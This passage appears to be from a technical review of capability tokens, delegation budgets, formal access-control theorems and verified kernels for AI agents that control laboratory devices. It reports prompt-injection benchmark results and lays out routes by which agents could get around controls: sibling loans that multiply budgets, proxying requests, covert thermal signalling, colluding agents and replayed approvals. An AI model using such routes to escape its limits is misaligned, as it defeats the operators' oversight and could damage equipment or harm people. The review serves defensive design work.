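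*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) places a check between an agent and every tool it calls. The agent proposes a call and declares a purpose from a fixed list. If a written policy permits the call, a policy engine issues a signed token, and a separate gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call.

The token specifies the agent, session, action, resource and declared purpose. It also has an ID number, issue and expiry times, and a limit on the number of calls. It records the agent's trust score, the permissions the agent must already hold, the combinations of permissions it may not hold, and the matching audit log entry. The trust score starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each refusal or anomaly. With the default settings, an agent loses its right to write after two such events and all its rights after three.

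An agent can lend its token to another agent in the same session. The loan also records the lender, the borrower, the parent token and the number of further loans allowed. If a prime marks the child's values, the rule is:

- action′ = action and resource′ = resource
- budget′ ≤ budget
- expiry′ ≤ expiry
- depth′ < depth

Under this rule, a planning agent with a token for heating to 200 °C could not derive one for 80 °C, because the action and the resource have to stay the same. The policy's author would have to define "heat to at most 80 °C" as a separate permission. Macaroons are more flexible because a holder can add any condition that the gateway can check.

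Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AGENTCAP on two benchmarks that use planted text to try to redirect an agent. On the 949 attacked cases of AgentDojo, which cover banking, travel and office work, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 45.6% of the time without AGENTCAP and 5.1% with it. For GPT-5.4, the rate fell from 33.2% to zero. On the 1,054 cases of InjecAgent, the rate fell from 23.2% to 8.6% for GPT-4o and from about 12% to zero for GPT-5.4. Without attacks, agents completed between 2.0 and 7.2 percentage points fewer tasks with AGENTCAP than without it.

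These are good results, but each comes from a single run, and the attacks weren't adapted to the defence. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o used arguments that the policy had left unprotected, so the protection depended on how thorough the policy was. The benchmarks measure how well AGENTCAP decides whether to permit a call, so they provide little evidence about lending. To test lending, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried nine times to escalate a borrowed right or reuse it in an unrelated session, and AGENTCAP refused every attempt. A suite of 593 software tests also covers delegation, among other functions. Checking a chain of three loans took about 0.15 milliseconds.

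### Twelve heating cycles

Suppose the planning agent may run the heating block for at most 12 cycles, because the sample degrades after that. It lends this right to three agents, each with a budget of "at most 12". Each loan satisfies the rule, since 12 ≤ 12. But together the three agents may run 36 cycles, or 48 with the planning agent if it keeps its own 12. If each of the three lends to three more on the same terms, the total is 156.

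The comparison covers one child at a time. To preserve the overall limit, the children's budgets must add up to no more than the parent's, as they do if each child gets 4. A child's token alone can't be used to check this, because it lists its ancestors but not its siblings.

Some limits are safe to copy. Three agents that may each heat to 80 °C cannot reach 240 °C by taking turns, and an expiry of 14:30 is still 14:30 however many agents have it. The difficulty arises with quantities that people use up, such as cycles, reagent, energy or money. (Forces and heat from several devices can also add up physically, even when no agent exceeds its own limit.)

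AGENTCAP could still enforce the total limit if its gateway deducted the children's calls from the parent's budget, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't describe it doing so. The gateway checks the remaining budget of the token it receives and compares each child with a snapshot of the parent's limits taken when the token was lent, which can't reflect what siblings use afterwards. In their sample banking policy, a token for sending money allows one call within 30 seconds, and a supervisor could lend it to three workers at "at most 1" each without breaking the rule. The code may handle this in a way they don't mention, but the nine refused attempts, as described, may not have involved siblings.

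Macaroons make this simple to fix, because every macaroon derived from the planning agent's has the same identifier in its first line. The gateway can keep one count for that identifier and refuse further cycles after twelve. This enforces the total, but the fastest agent can use all twelve cycles and leave none for the others. Splitting the budget among the agents guarantees each one its share, but some cycles may go unused.

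### Moving the budget to the borrower

*Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) specifies how to split a budget reliably. Like HACP, it is an individual Internet-Draft. It combines a signed token with a shared database called the store. For each token, the store records a total, an amount reserved for operations about to happen, and an amount consumed. The remaining budget is the total minus the other two.

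Lending counts as spending. Before a child token becomes valid, the issuer reserves the child's amount from the parent and marks it as consumed, in a record tied to that exact child. The planning agent's account would change like this:

| Step | Reserved | Consumed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Reserve 4 for the first child | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Complete the first loan | 0 | 4 | 8 |
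| Complete the second loan of 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Complete the third loan of 4 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Request a fourth loan of 4 | refused | 12 | 0 |

If the planning agent had tried to lend 12 to each child, the store would have allowed the first loan and refused the others. Schrock requires implementers to test this case with at least three children asking at the same moment. Schrock's own implementation includes tests in which several children ask for too much at the same time, but it doesn't yet meet the whole specification, and there is no independent implementation.

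The drawback is that a gateway can no longer rely on the token alone. The signature proves that somebody granted twelve cycles, but not how many are left. If two gateways accept the same token and keep separate records, each can allow all twelve cycles. Schrock therefore requires every gateway that accepts a token, or any token descended from it, to use the same store. A gateway that loses its connection to the store must refuse the token.

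For a single actuator this may be a minor drawback. The heating block has only one gateway, which can keep the store in its own memory and continue checking commands when the laboratory's network fails. Agents would lose only the ability to lend to each other while out of contact with the gateway. The drawback is greater if the twelve cycles are shared across three heating blocks in different buildings. Somebody could give each block's gateway four cycles in advance, but a block that had used its four would then have to stop even if the others were idle.

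### When nobody knows whether the command ran

A budget also goes wrong if the system counts one action twice or two actions as one. Suppose the gateway tells the block to run a cycle and gets no reply. The block may have run the cycle, or it may never have received the command.

Schrock counts a cycle as used even if it may not have run. The store moves the amount from reserved to consumed just before the command goes out, and gives it back only if the records prove that the command never left. At worst, the sample gets eleven of its twelve cycles and the chemist has to approve another. Giving the cycle back without that proof could result in thirteen. This is sensible for commands that add heat, but the command that switches the heater off should not be deducted from the same budget, because an agent that had used up its budget would be unable to stop the heating.

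AI agents make this uncertainty more serious because they often try again. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave agents from three model families 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and changes to credentials, and left the outcome unclear in four ways. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 10,152 runs. The agent requested an equivalent action again in 39.8% of runs. The rate was 58% when the confirmation was lost, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous reply and 24% after a handover or restart.

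Single-use tokens don't stop an agent from repeating an approved action, because the agent can request another token after using the first, and an issuer that records only used tokens will provide it. Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay. Their remedy, CapLease, keeps a lasting record of each approval, filed under the exact action and the user's confirmation. A second request for the same action under the same confirmation matches the existing record and gets no new budget. Lending also draws on that budget, so a parent and child can't each use the full amount, as in Schrock's design.

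Each use then passes through three states. It starts as "issued" and becomes "prepared" just before the tool receives the command. If several programs try to prepare the same use at once, only one succeeds. The system sends the command with a fixed key, and the use becomes "committed" when the tool returns a receipt with that key. After a crash, the system sends the command again with the same key, and a tool that has stored the key returns the earlier result instead of acting again.

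Xu and colleagues compared CapLease with several existing controls on 282 workflows. Progent, PACT and AIRGuard check whether an action is authorised, while SUDP issues a single-use grant for one exact operation. Xu and colleagues also tested their own alternative, Server Ledger, which keeps the same records as CapLease but leaves all the details on a server. The figures show how often each failure got through.

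| System | Unauthorised first action | New token for an approval already used | Same token used twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 11.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CapLease with an authorisation check | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server Ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the first three, which were not designed to count uses. The tie between the last two rows is more informative. A token containing all its limits protected against replay no better than a plain record on a server, so the protection came from the record.

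In another test, the researchers killed and restarted the system on 12,000 schedules, at twelve points in the process. No approval was used beyond its budget as long as the tool stored its keys, but a tool that didn't store them produced duplicate effects.

Few actuators meet that condition today without extra engineering, because the device's controller would have to store the keys in memory that survives a power cut. Some commands, such as "set the block to 80 °C", are harmless to repeat, but repeating "dispense 5 ml" would dispense too much. If a pump loses power after 3 ml, repeating the command gives too much and skipping it gives too little. Xu and colleagues tested software actions, which are less likely to stop halfway.

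Their system also depends on accurate descriptions of the tools. When they deliberately labelled tools that change things as read-only, 97% of 9,584 security cases ended in an unsafe action. It is easy to mislabel a tool this way by accident in a laboratory where users describe each device in their own words, as they do with the Model Hardware Standard.

### Extra rules for physical devices

*Governed Action Protocol (GAP)* (Shovan, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, covers door locks, infusion pumps and industrial valves as well as software. A device's declaration marks any capability that could cause physical harm, and stricter rules then apply. A borrower may not lend the right onward unless the grant expressly allows it. A child grant inherits all the preconditions of its ancestors. If a command needs a person's approval, the gateway may not treat a failure to answer in time as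 consent. A device must refuse commands if its list of withdrawn rights is out of date. For actions that are also irreversible or critical, a device may work offline only if the policy explicitly permits it.

Shovan also requires gateways to reject negative numbers wherever a grant limits a value. Otherwise, if an arm may move "at most 10 cm", a command to move −500 cm would pass the test, because −500 is less than 10. But the rule is too strict for many machines. A laboratory freezer needs to accept −20 °C, and an arm may need coordinates on both sides of zero. A lower limit alongside the upper one would work better, and GAP already has a way to write one.

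The draft's rules for lending compare limits on the values in a command but don't cover the number of uses, so they don't solve the problem of the 36 cycles. An operator can solve it by assigning all the grants to a shared pool, for which the gateway keeps one count.

GAP handles repeated commands less well than CapLease. A gateway recognises a repeat by a key the agent supplies, but for physical devices it may do so for at most 60 seconds. An agent that waits two minutes for a reply and then retries could run the heater twice, unless a limit on the number of uses stops it.

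### How easy lending should be

By default, then, GAP forbids a borrower to lend a dangerous right onward. Bucci and colleagues, whose report Alan Karp edited for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, argue for the opposite approach. They start from seven aspects of sharing that Marc Stiegler identified in everyday life and that computer systems support poorly. In the laboratory cell, these would mean:

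- Dynamic: the planning agent can lend the gripper at once, without waiting for an administrator.
- Attenuated: it can lend part of a right, such as heating to 80 °C out of 200 °C.
- Chained: the heating agent can lend what it has borrowed.
- Composable: the transport agent can use the arm, on loan from the planning agent, and a door, on loan from the building's system, in one request.
- Revocable: a lender can take a right back, as far as the network allows.
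- Accountable: each lender can name somebody responsible for the loan.
- Cross-organisation: a visiting company's agent can borrow the arm although the two firms share no accounts.

Supporters of onward lending argue that lending narrow rights limits the damage from faults, and that agents will find a way around any ban on lending. If the heating agent starts a helper program to watch the temperature and lends it only the right to read it, a fault in the helper can't turn on the heater. The Decentralized Identity Foundation suggests a milder rule than a ban, a request not to lend onward, with a place for the borrower to record why it did so anyway.

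Bucci and colleagues admit that the argument is weaker for AI agents than for people. Every type of token depends on a secret, and nobody knows whether agents can keep one. Lenders can hold a careless colleague responsible, but the threat of punishment has little effect on an agent, and one that runs for ten seconds is gone before anyone reads the log. The person who wrote the original instruction may have asked for something harmless. Karp proposes using an ordinary program, with no AI in it, to hold the secrets and decide which requests to pass on.

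Each extra program that borrows a physical device gives planted text another route to the motor, and that program must also stop before a technician can reach into the cell. This is a reason for Shovan's default, although a borrower can still relay commands for other programs. Neither document reports an experiment on which policy leads to fewer accidents.

None of the seven aspects covers the total across loans. Three loans of twelve cycles each could satisfy all seven and still ruin the sample. The store has to approve every loan to keep the total at twelve, so an agent that has lost its connection could not lend any cycles, even for an urgent job.

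## Theorems on whether a right can reach the wrong program

A signed token stops a borrower from widening a right, but it doesn't determine which programs the right may eventually reach. The heating agent could lend the right to a helper, the helper could lend it to the transport agent, and so on through programs that don't exist yet. Testing a few likely sequences isn't enough, because the sequence that gives the right to the wrong program may be forty steps long. In the 1970s, computer scientists formally asked whether any sequence of steps could give a program a particular right it didn't hold before, given the rights that programs hold at the start and the rules for changing them.

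### Commands that change the table of rights

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, took a matrix like Lampson's and allowed only a finite list of commands to change it. A command tests whether certain rights are present in certain entries of the matrix and, if they are, carries out a fixed series of operations. Each operation enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. Commands contain no loops, and they can't test whether a right is absent.

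In the laboratory cell, a command for lending the right to heat might look like this:

```
command LEND_HEAT(lender, borrower, device)
    if "own" is in (lender, device)
    then enter "heat" into (borrower, device)
```

If the planning agent owns the heating block, it can run this command with the heating agent as the borrower. The heating agent then has "heat" but not "own", so it can't run the command.

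A command leaks a right if it enters the right in a cell of the access matrix that did not contain it. This is a leak even if the command deletes the right in its next operation, because a program could use the right in between, for example to open a gripper that is holding a flask. A starting matrix is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands would leak the right.

By this definition most useful systems are unsafe, since LEND_HEAT leaks "heat" even when used properly. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing the trusted programs from the matrix before checking whether a right can leak. To find out whether lending to the heating agent is risky, an engineer would remove the planning agent, which can always lend to anybody, and check whether the right can still spread. But somebody has to decide which programs to trust, and a planning agent that reads documents from outsiders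 is a poor candidate.

### A computer hidden in the matrix

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every list of commands and every starting matrix, whether a right can reach the wrong program. Their proof uses the Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite number of internal states. No algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

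The proof turns each cell of the Turing machine's tape into a program in the matrix. Each program owns the next, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the program holds to itself. The program at the head's position also holds a right to itself that represents the Turing machine's current state. A right called "end" marks the last cell.

Suppose the tape reads W, X, Y, Z, the head is on the second cell, and the machine is in state q. Its instructions for this situation are to replace X with Y, move left and enter state p. The programs' rights to themselves change as follows:

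| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Program 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | W | X, q | Y | Z, end |
| After | W, p | Y | Y | Z, end |

A single command can do this. It first checks that one program owns the next and that the owned program has the rights "q" and "X" to itself. It then replaces those two rights with "Y" and enters "p" for the program on the left. Other commands move the head right and create a new program when the head runs past the current end of the tape.

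At most one command can apply at any moment, so the matrix follows the machine exactly. The right that stands for the final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always detect leaks could therefore also determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

The construction is artificial, since nobody would give a laboratory program a right called "X" to itself, but it shows that even these very simple commands can carry out any computation. It also rules out finding a separate algorithm for each system, because a single list of commands can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program.

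The theorem has held up, although Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors elsewhere in the 1976 paper, one of which several textbooks had copied. In a proof about a restricted class of systems, Harrison and colleagues had wrongly assumed that deletions could never help to cause a leak. A right that is already in every entry can't leak until something deletes it. Tripunitara and Li repaired that proof and also showed that the general question remains undecidable when it concerns one named program and one named device, which is usually what an engineer wants to know.

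They prefer a definition that compares each entry with its initial contents. Under the 1976 definition, if the transport agent gives back the arm at noon and borrows it again at one o'clock, the right to the arm counts as leaked.

### Rules that an algorithm can check

Miller and Shapiro complain that people often take the theorem to mean that safety is undecidable for every system, when it means that it is "depressingly easy" to write rules whose safety is undecidable. Harrison and colleagues identified some restrictions that make safety decidable, and the lecture slides *Decidability* (2014) list others.

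| Restriction on the commands | Can an algorithm always detect a possible leak? |
|---|---|
| None | no |
| No command deletes or destroys anything | no |
| Each command carries out only one operation | yes |
| No command creates anything | yes, but perhaps very slowly |
| Each command tests at most one right, and none destroys anything | yes |

Harrison and colleagues admit that limiting each command to one operation is too strict for most systems. Starting a helper program and getting control of it takes two operations.

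Banning creation makes the number of possible matrices finite. With three agents, four devices and six kinds of right, the matrix has 126 places where a right can be present or absent, which gives about 8.5 × 10³⁷ combinations. An algorithm may not need to check them all, but Harrison and colleagues proved that this restricted problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast method for all such problems. The ban would also be hard to keep in practice, because AI agents tend to start helpers.

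The last row is more useful. LEND_HEAT tests one right, a command for starting a helper tests none, and a command for withdrawing a right has to test only ownership. If the laboratory cell had no other rules, an algorithm could decide whether "heat" might leak. However, requiring a lender to have both a right to the device and a connection to the borrower, which is a sensible precaution, would take the cell out of this class because the command would then test two rights. The engineer would need a proof for that particular set of rules.

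### Take and grant

*A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (Jones, Lipton and Snyder, 1976) gave such a proof for a small, fixed set of rules. The three had noticed that many supposedly secure systems were broken within hours, and they blamed informal arguments that overlooked how simple rules can interact. Lipton and Snyder continued this work in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (1977).

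Their take-grant model is a graph. Each node is either an active process or a passive object, such as a file, and each arrow carries the rights that one node has to another. Two rights are special. "Take" over a node lets a process copy that node's rights for itself, and "grant" lets it give the node copies of its own. The original model had one more rule, but Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, uses these four:

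| Rule | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Take | process A has "take" over B, and B has a right to C | A also has that right to C |
| Grant | process A has "grant" over B, and A has a right to C | B also has that right to C |
| Create | A is a process | A makes a new node and has any rights it chooses to that node |
| Remove | process A has a right to B | A gives up that right |

Any way of getting another program's capabilities without its help counts as a take right. For example, if agents' bearer tokens appear in their logs, permission to read an agent's logs amounts to a take right over that agent.

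When every node is an active process, A can acquire a right to C if and only if two conditions hold:

- Some process already has that right to C.
- A chain of arrows connects A to that process, and each arrow in the chain carries "take" or "grant".

The direction of the arrows doesn't matter, provided the processes cooperate.

A right can't spread without such a chain. Two processes are in the same group if a chain connects them. Taking and granting copy rights only between members of one group. If the copied right is itself a take or grant right, the new arrow joins two nodes that were already in the same group. Creating a node adds it to its creator's group, and removing a right can only split a group. Separate groups therefore never join, however many nodes their members create.

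This leads to a quick test for whether the planning agent can ever acquire the right to heat:

1. Mark every process that has the right to heat.
2. Start at the planning agent and follow every arrow that carries "take" or "grant", ignoring its direction.
3. If the search reaches a marked process, the right can leak to the planning agent. If it doesn't, no sequence of the four rules can cause the leak.

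The search needs to visit each process and each arrow only once, so the time grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

### The planner and the supervisor

Suppose the chemist no longer trusts the planning agent with the heating block and gives the right to heat to a separate supervisor program. An engineer has also given the planning agent a take right over the supervisor, perhaps to help with debugging. The graph has two arrows. (The heating block appears as its driver program, so every node is active.)

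- planning agent → supervisor: take
- supervisor → heating block: heat

The planning agent's row in the table of rights shows nothing for the heating block, but the agent can take the "heat" right from the supervisor in one step, without the supervisor doing anything.

If the engineer removes the take arrow before the planning agent has used it, the search from the planning agent reaches no other process, so the leak stays closed whatever the two programs do under these rules. If the engineer removes the arrow after the agent has used it, the agent still has its own copy of "heat". The "remove" rule doesn't help much here because a process can use it only to give up its own rights, so the engineer has to cut the arrow from outside the model.

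Other connections could also leak the right. It can still leak if the arrow is reversed, so that the supervisor has "take" over the planning agent, as Bishop's *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* shows for arrows of this kind. The reversed arrow looks harmless because supervisors ought to be able to inspect planners. The table compares three arrangements.

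| Arrows between the programs | How the planning agent gets "heat" | Processes that must act |
|---|---|---|
| Planner has "take" over supervisor | It takes "heat" from the supervisor. | planner |
| Supervisor has "take" over planner | The planner creates a mailbox, with "take" and "grant" over it. The supervisor takes "grant" over the mailbox from the planner and uses it to put "heat" there. The planner takes "heat" out. | planner, supervisor |
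| Planner and supervisor both have "grant" over the transport agent | The planner creates a mailbox and gives the transport agent "grant" over it. The supervisor grants "heat" to the transport agent, which puts it in the mailbox. The planner takes "heat" out. | all three |

Snyder gives a method for finding the smallest number of processes that must act for a right to reach the wrong program, and calls this number the size of the conspiracy. Three agents that run on the same language model and read the same planted text may all go along with it, so a larger conspiracy is not necessarily less likely.

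He also distinguishes theft, in which no original holder of the right grants it to anybody. A process can steal a right if and only if it could acquire "take" over a process that holds the right. In the laboratory, theft is possible only in the arrangement where the planning agent has "take" over the supervisor. In the other arrangements, the supervisor has to grant "heat" to something, so a supervisor whose fixed code never grants it would prevent the leak. It would be reasonable to rely on this if the supervisor were forty lines of ordinary code, but not if it were another language model.

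The direction of the arrows matters again when the graph includes passive objects. If two agents share a folder that can hold capabilities, a right can pass through it when one agent has "grant" over the folder and the other has "take". If both have only "grant", they can put rights in but not get them out, and if both have only "take", neither can put any in. Bishop's version of the theorem covers such graphs by listing which sequences of arrows can carry a right between two active processes, and the test still takes linear time.

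The model does not represent temperatures or expiry times, so "heat to 80 °C" and "heat to 200 °C" would have to be separate rights. It also has no way to mark a right as non-transferable, so the only way to stop a process from sharing a right is to control the process's connections.

### Boebert's objection to transferable capabilities

The dispute over whether capability systems can control those connections began with a 1984 paper by the security researcher Earl Boebert. Miller and colleagues set out the argument, which concerns a military secrecy policy with two rules. A program may read only information at or below its own clearance level, and write only to places at or above it. Together, these rules stop secrets from moving to lower levels.

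In the laboratory, suppose the heating agent has high clearance because it works from a customer's secret recipe. The transport agent has low clearance. A job log is at the low level and the recipe file is at the high level, so the policy allows these capabilities:

| | Job log (low) | Recipe file (high) |
|---|---|---|
| Transport agent (low) | read, write | write |
| Heating agent (high) | read | read, write |

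Boebert's attack takes three steps:

1. The transport agent writes its own capability for writing to the log into the log.
2. The heating agent reads the log, as the policy allows, and now has that capability.
3. The heating agent copies the recipe into the log, where the transport agent can read it.

The machine permits every step. Boebert concluded that an "unmodified" capability machine, which controls access only through capabilities, can't enforce the policy. The same trick works for machinery, because the transport agent could put its capability for the arm in the log and let the heating agent move the arm.

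In *On Access Checking in Capability-Based Systems*, Kain and Landwehr (1987) traced the problem to the assumption that capabilities may be moved under the same rules as ordinary data. They classified capability designs to show where the necessary details differ. In the example, a designer could add a check at either of two points.

In one case, the heating agent copies the capability out of the log. The system would compare the capability with the agent's clearance and refuse to grant the right to write. This stops the attack only if the system can detect every such copy.

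The system could instead refuse the write when the heating agent uses the capability, because the agent's clearance is higher than the log's level. This works even if nobody saw the capability being copied, but the system also has to identify the program using it, which a capability was supposed to make unnecessary.

Miller and colleagues replied that most capability systems need neither check. Boebert's attack requires the transport agent to store a capability as data. In an operating system such as KeyKOS, the kernel keeps capabilities separate from data, so the designer can let data cross between the two clearance levels while blocking capabilities. The transport agent could still write "flask in place" in the log, but it couldn't store the capability there. Miller and colleagues cite a formal proof that separate controls on data and capabilities are enough to enforce the policy.

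Miller and colleagues think the disagreement arose because people had different models in mind. If capabilities are like door keys, which anyone can copy and give to anyone else, Boebert is right. In what they call the object-capability model, a program can send a capability to another program only if it already has a capability for reaching that program. Miller and Shapiro put this as "only connectivity begets connectivity", and much the same fact keeps two groups apart in the take-grant model.

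Peter Gutmann, a security researcher at the University of Auckland, disputed Miller and colleagues' argument on a mailing list in 2015. He wrote that anyone could "demolish" myths by choosing examples carefully and proposing solutions that need not work in practice. This is a little unfair to KeyKOS, which was a working system. Paul Karger wrote in 1988 that capability systems were fundamentally unable to confine programs, but later in the same work he described how KeyKOS confined them.

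Gutmann has a better case for AI agents. Miller and colleagues concede that Boebert's result is valid wherever a system can't tell capabilities from data. Macaroons and Biscuit tokens are data, so the transport agent can paste one into a log, an email or a prompt. Landau (2025), in *Capabilities in production systems*, makes the same point about links for sharing online documents, which anybody can publish.

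Agents at different companies don't share a kernel that could keep tokens separate from text. Karp explained in *Comparing capability systems* (March 2026) that the Decentralized Identity Foundation's group on delegation had ruled out capabilities enforced by hardware or an operating system for this reason. He expected the group to choose signed certificates. The reply to Boebert is sound, but it defends a kind of capability that these agents probably won't use with each other.

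Tying a token to a secret key helps only partly. If the transport agent's token works only with the transport agent's key, a copy in the log is useless to the heating agent. But if the transport agent may lend its right, it can sign a new token for the heating agent's key and paste that into the log instead. To stop this, a laboratory has to add one of the extra checks. For actuators, it would make sense to check each command at the gateway, which receives them all anyway.

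### Acting on another program's behalf

Even if the engineers keep every capability inside the program that received it, the transport agent can still get heat by asking the helpful heating agent for it, for example through the job log. Miller and Shapiro call this proxying.

Nothing here counts as a leak under any of the theorems so far, because they deal with copies of a right and the heating agent made no copy. For the same reason, a rule against passing tokens does not cover the request.

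Bishop's model covers part of this with a separate set of rules for information. If one process can write to a file and another can read it, the graph gets a dashed arrow to show that information can pass between them. Searching the dashed arrows would show that the transport agent can send messages to the heating agent, but not whether the heating agent will comply with them.

A ban on passing tokens still has some value. The heating agent can act as a proxy only while it is running, and it can stop at any time. It also can't continue as a proxy once the planning agent withdraws its right. A copied bearer token, by contrast, could keep working after the heating agent had shut down.

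Proxying also weakens a guarantee about narrowed rights. Wei and Xiong prove, under stated assumptions, that no borrower in a chain of loans can widen a right. But the heating agent, limited to 80 °C, can ask the planning agent, limited to 200 °C, to heat the block to 150 °C. If the planning agent agrees, the sample is ruined even though no loan widened a right. Requests to agents earlier in the chain are therefore more dangerous than requests between borrowers with equally narrow rights.

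### Confinement

Confinement prevents proxying by cutting off communication. A confined program can't send messages or rights to anything outside a known set of programs, because it has no reference through which to send them.

In Miller and Shapiro's model, a trusted component called a loader starts each new program. The program's creator gives the loader the code and a complete list of the references the program will start with. The loader gives the creator the only reference to the new program. If none of the starting references leads outside, the program can't get one that does later, because it can get new references only through those it already has. An engineer can check this without reading the program's code, which is useful when the program relies on a language model.

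The planning agent could start the heating agent with only two references, one for heating the block to at most 80 °C and one for reading the fan's speed. The transport agent then has no way to ask the heating agent for heat. The planning agent can still send the heating agent instructions, because it received the reference to that agent. It must not share that reference or act as a proxy itself by forwarding the transport agent's requests.

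The heating agent needs to know when a flask has arrived. It could use a sensor on the block, but if it heats the block whenever the sensor detects a flask, the transport agent can start the heating by putting one down. The planning agent could instead use the day's schedule to decide when to heat the block, which would make the cell safer but slower to react when a flask is late. Every channel that helps the agents coordinate also lets one agent influence another, so designers have to choose which influence to accept.

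Confinement also fails if an agent has general access to a network. Wei and Xiong report a 2026 study of 7,973 online servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard through which agents call tools. About 41% offered tools without authentication. An agent that can reach such a server can use its tools without a capability, and so can anyone who wants to leave the agent a message there.

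Covert channels are harder to close. They carry information through something nobody designed for communication, such as how busy one program keeps a shared processor. Miller and Shapiro leave them out of their analysis. In a laboratory, the heating agent could signal to the transport agent by warming and cooling the block in view of a thermal camera.

The theorems also leave out the devices' physical effects on each other. They track only rights, so a take-grant graph is the same whether the block is at 20 °C or 200 °C. Suppose the transport agent, which has no right to the extractor fan, parks the arm across the fan's intake, and the fumes stay in the room. No right has moved, and the linear-time test would correctly report that the transport agent can never acquire the right to control the fan.

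## Verified operating-system kernels and the aircraft tests

The take-grant theorems describe what can happen if a computer follows four rules. On a real machine, the operating system's kernel has to enforce those rules, and the kernel is a program with bugs. It runs with full control of the hardware, so one faulty line can give a process a right that no sequence of takes and grants would produce. Heiser (2020), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, estimates that the Linux kernel has about 20 million lines of code and tens of thousands of bugs.

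seL4, a kernel that Heiser's group in Sydney developed, has about 10,000 lines. It isolates programs from each other, passes messages between them, controls access to memory and processor time, and does little else. File storage and networking run as ordinary programs on top of it. seL4 controls access through capabilities, and it is small enough that researchers could prove that its code does what its specification requires.

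### How seL4 stores and lends rights

The seL4 kernel keeps capabilities in tables called CNodes, in memory that programs cannot write to. A program never handles a capability directly but refers to it by its position in a table, much as in Dennis and Van Horn's 1966 design. If the heating agent asks to send a message through position 7, the kernel looks up that position in the agent's table, checks that the capability there includes the right to send, and delivers the message. Boebert's trick of writing a capability into the job log therefore fails on seL4, as it did on KeyKOS.

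Capabilities never change once they exist, so a lender narrows a right by making a reduced copy. Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone describe the rule in *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel*. The lender supplies a list of rights, and the copy gets only those also in the original. If the original has "read" and "write", the list "read" produces a read-only copy. The list "read, grant" produces the same copy, since the original has no "grant" right.

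The kernel's access-control model has only four rights: read, write, grant and create. None of them can express "heat to at most 80 °C". A designer can enforce that limit by giving the heating agent a capability for a channel to a gateway, while the gateway keeps the capability for the heater's driver. The kernel then ensures that the agent can't bypass the gateway, but the gateway's comparison with 80 °C is ordinary code that somebody else must write correctly.

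The kernel also records which capability each copy came from, in a structure called the capability derivation tree. Suppose the planning agent has the original capability for a channel and lends a copy to the heating agent, which lends a further copy to a helper. When the planning agent revokes what it lent, the kernel follows the tree and deletes both copies. The planning agent doesn't need to know that the helper exists or use a forwarder.

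Revoking a large tree of capabilities could take long enough to delay urgent work, so seL4 splits the job into short steps and checks for waiting interrupts between them. A command that was already waiting may still arrive after the revocation, because the kernel saves time by not rechecking the sender's capability when a delayed message goes through.

This works because every copy is in one kernel's memory. A language model in a distant data centre doesn't run on the robot's kernel, so it would have to send its commands to a local program that holds the capabilities for it. The connection between them would still need something like the signed tokens described earlier.

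### One driver, one device

seL4 runs device drivers as ordinary programs, with exceptions such as the timer driver, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A driver controls a device mainly by reading and writing its registers, which the processor treats as memory addresses. Writing a number to one register might set the heater's power.

seL4 divides memory into blocks called frames, and a program can reach a frame only if somebody with a capability for it has mapped it into that program's address space. The heater's driver therefore needs the frame that contains the heater's registers, a capability for the heater's interrupt (the signal a device sends when it needs attention) and a channel to the gateway. It gets no frame for the extractor fan. If it tries to write to the fan's registers, the processor's memory hardware blocks the attempt.

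The wiring limits how finely a designer can divide control this way. If the arm and the gripper share one bus controller, that controller's driver can reach both, and another trusted program is needed to separate them. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, uses small modules called virtualizers to share a device between programs. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the LionsOS driver for one Ethernet controller has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver.

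LionsOS fixes all its modules and their connections before the machine starts. This makes the table of rights much easier to check, but it would also prevent the planning agent from lending the gripper to a program that nobody had planned for.

### Processor time as a right

A robot arm's controller has to recalculate its motor commands on schedule. A program with no right to the arm could still disturb it by using up the processor time the controller needs. In one version of seL4, a program therefore also needs a capability to use processor time. This scheduling-context capability contains a time budget and a period, and its holder can run for at most the budgeted time in each period.

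Heiser gives an example of an autonomous vehicle with two programs:

| Program | Priority | Budget | Period | Largest share of the processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network driver | high | 3 µs | 10 µs | 30% |
| Control loop | low | 3 ms | 5 ms | 60% |

The driver has higher priority than the control loop and can interrupt it whenever a message arrives, but the driver can use only about 1.5 ms in every 5 ms. That leaves 3.5 ms for the loop, which never needs more than 3 ms, so even a hostile driver can't make the loop late. Older systems protect the loop by giving each program a fixed time slot, but then a message might have to wait 5 ms.

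A program that provides a service can also run on its caller's allotted processor time. If the gateway works this way, an agent that floods it with requests uses up only its own time.

In March 2026 Heiser expected the proofs for this version to be finished in 2027. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announced the first of them in July, a proof that the code follows its specification on 64-bit RISC-V processors. The developers fixed several faults that work on these proofs uncovered.

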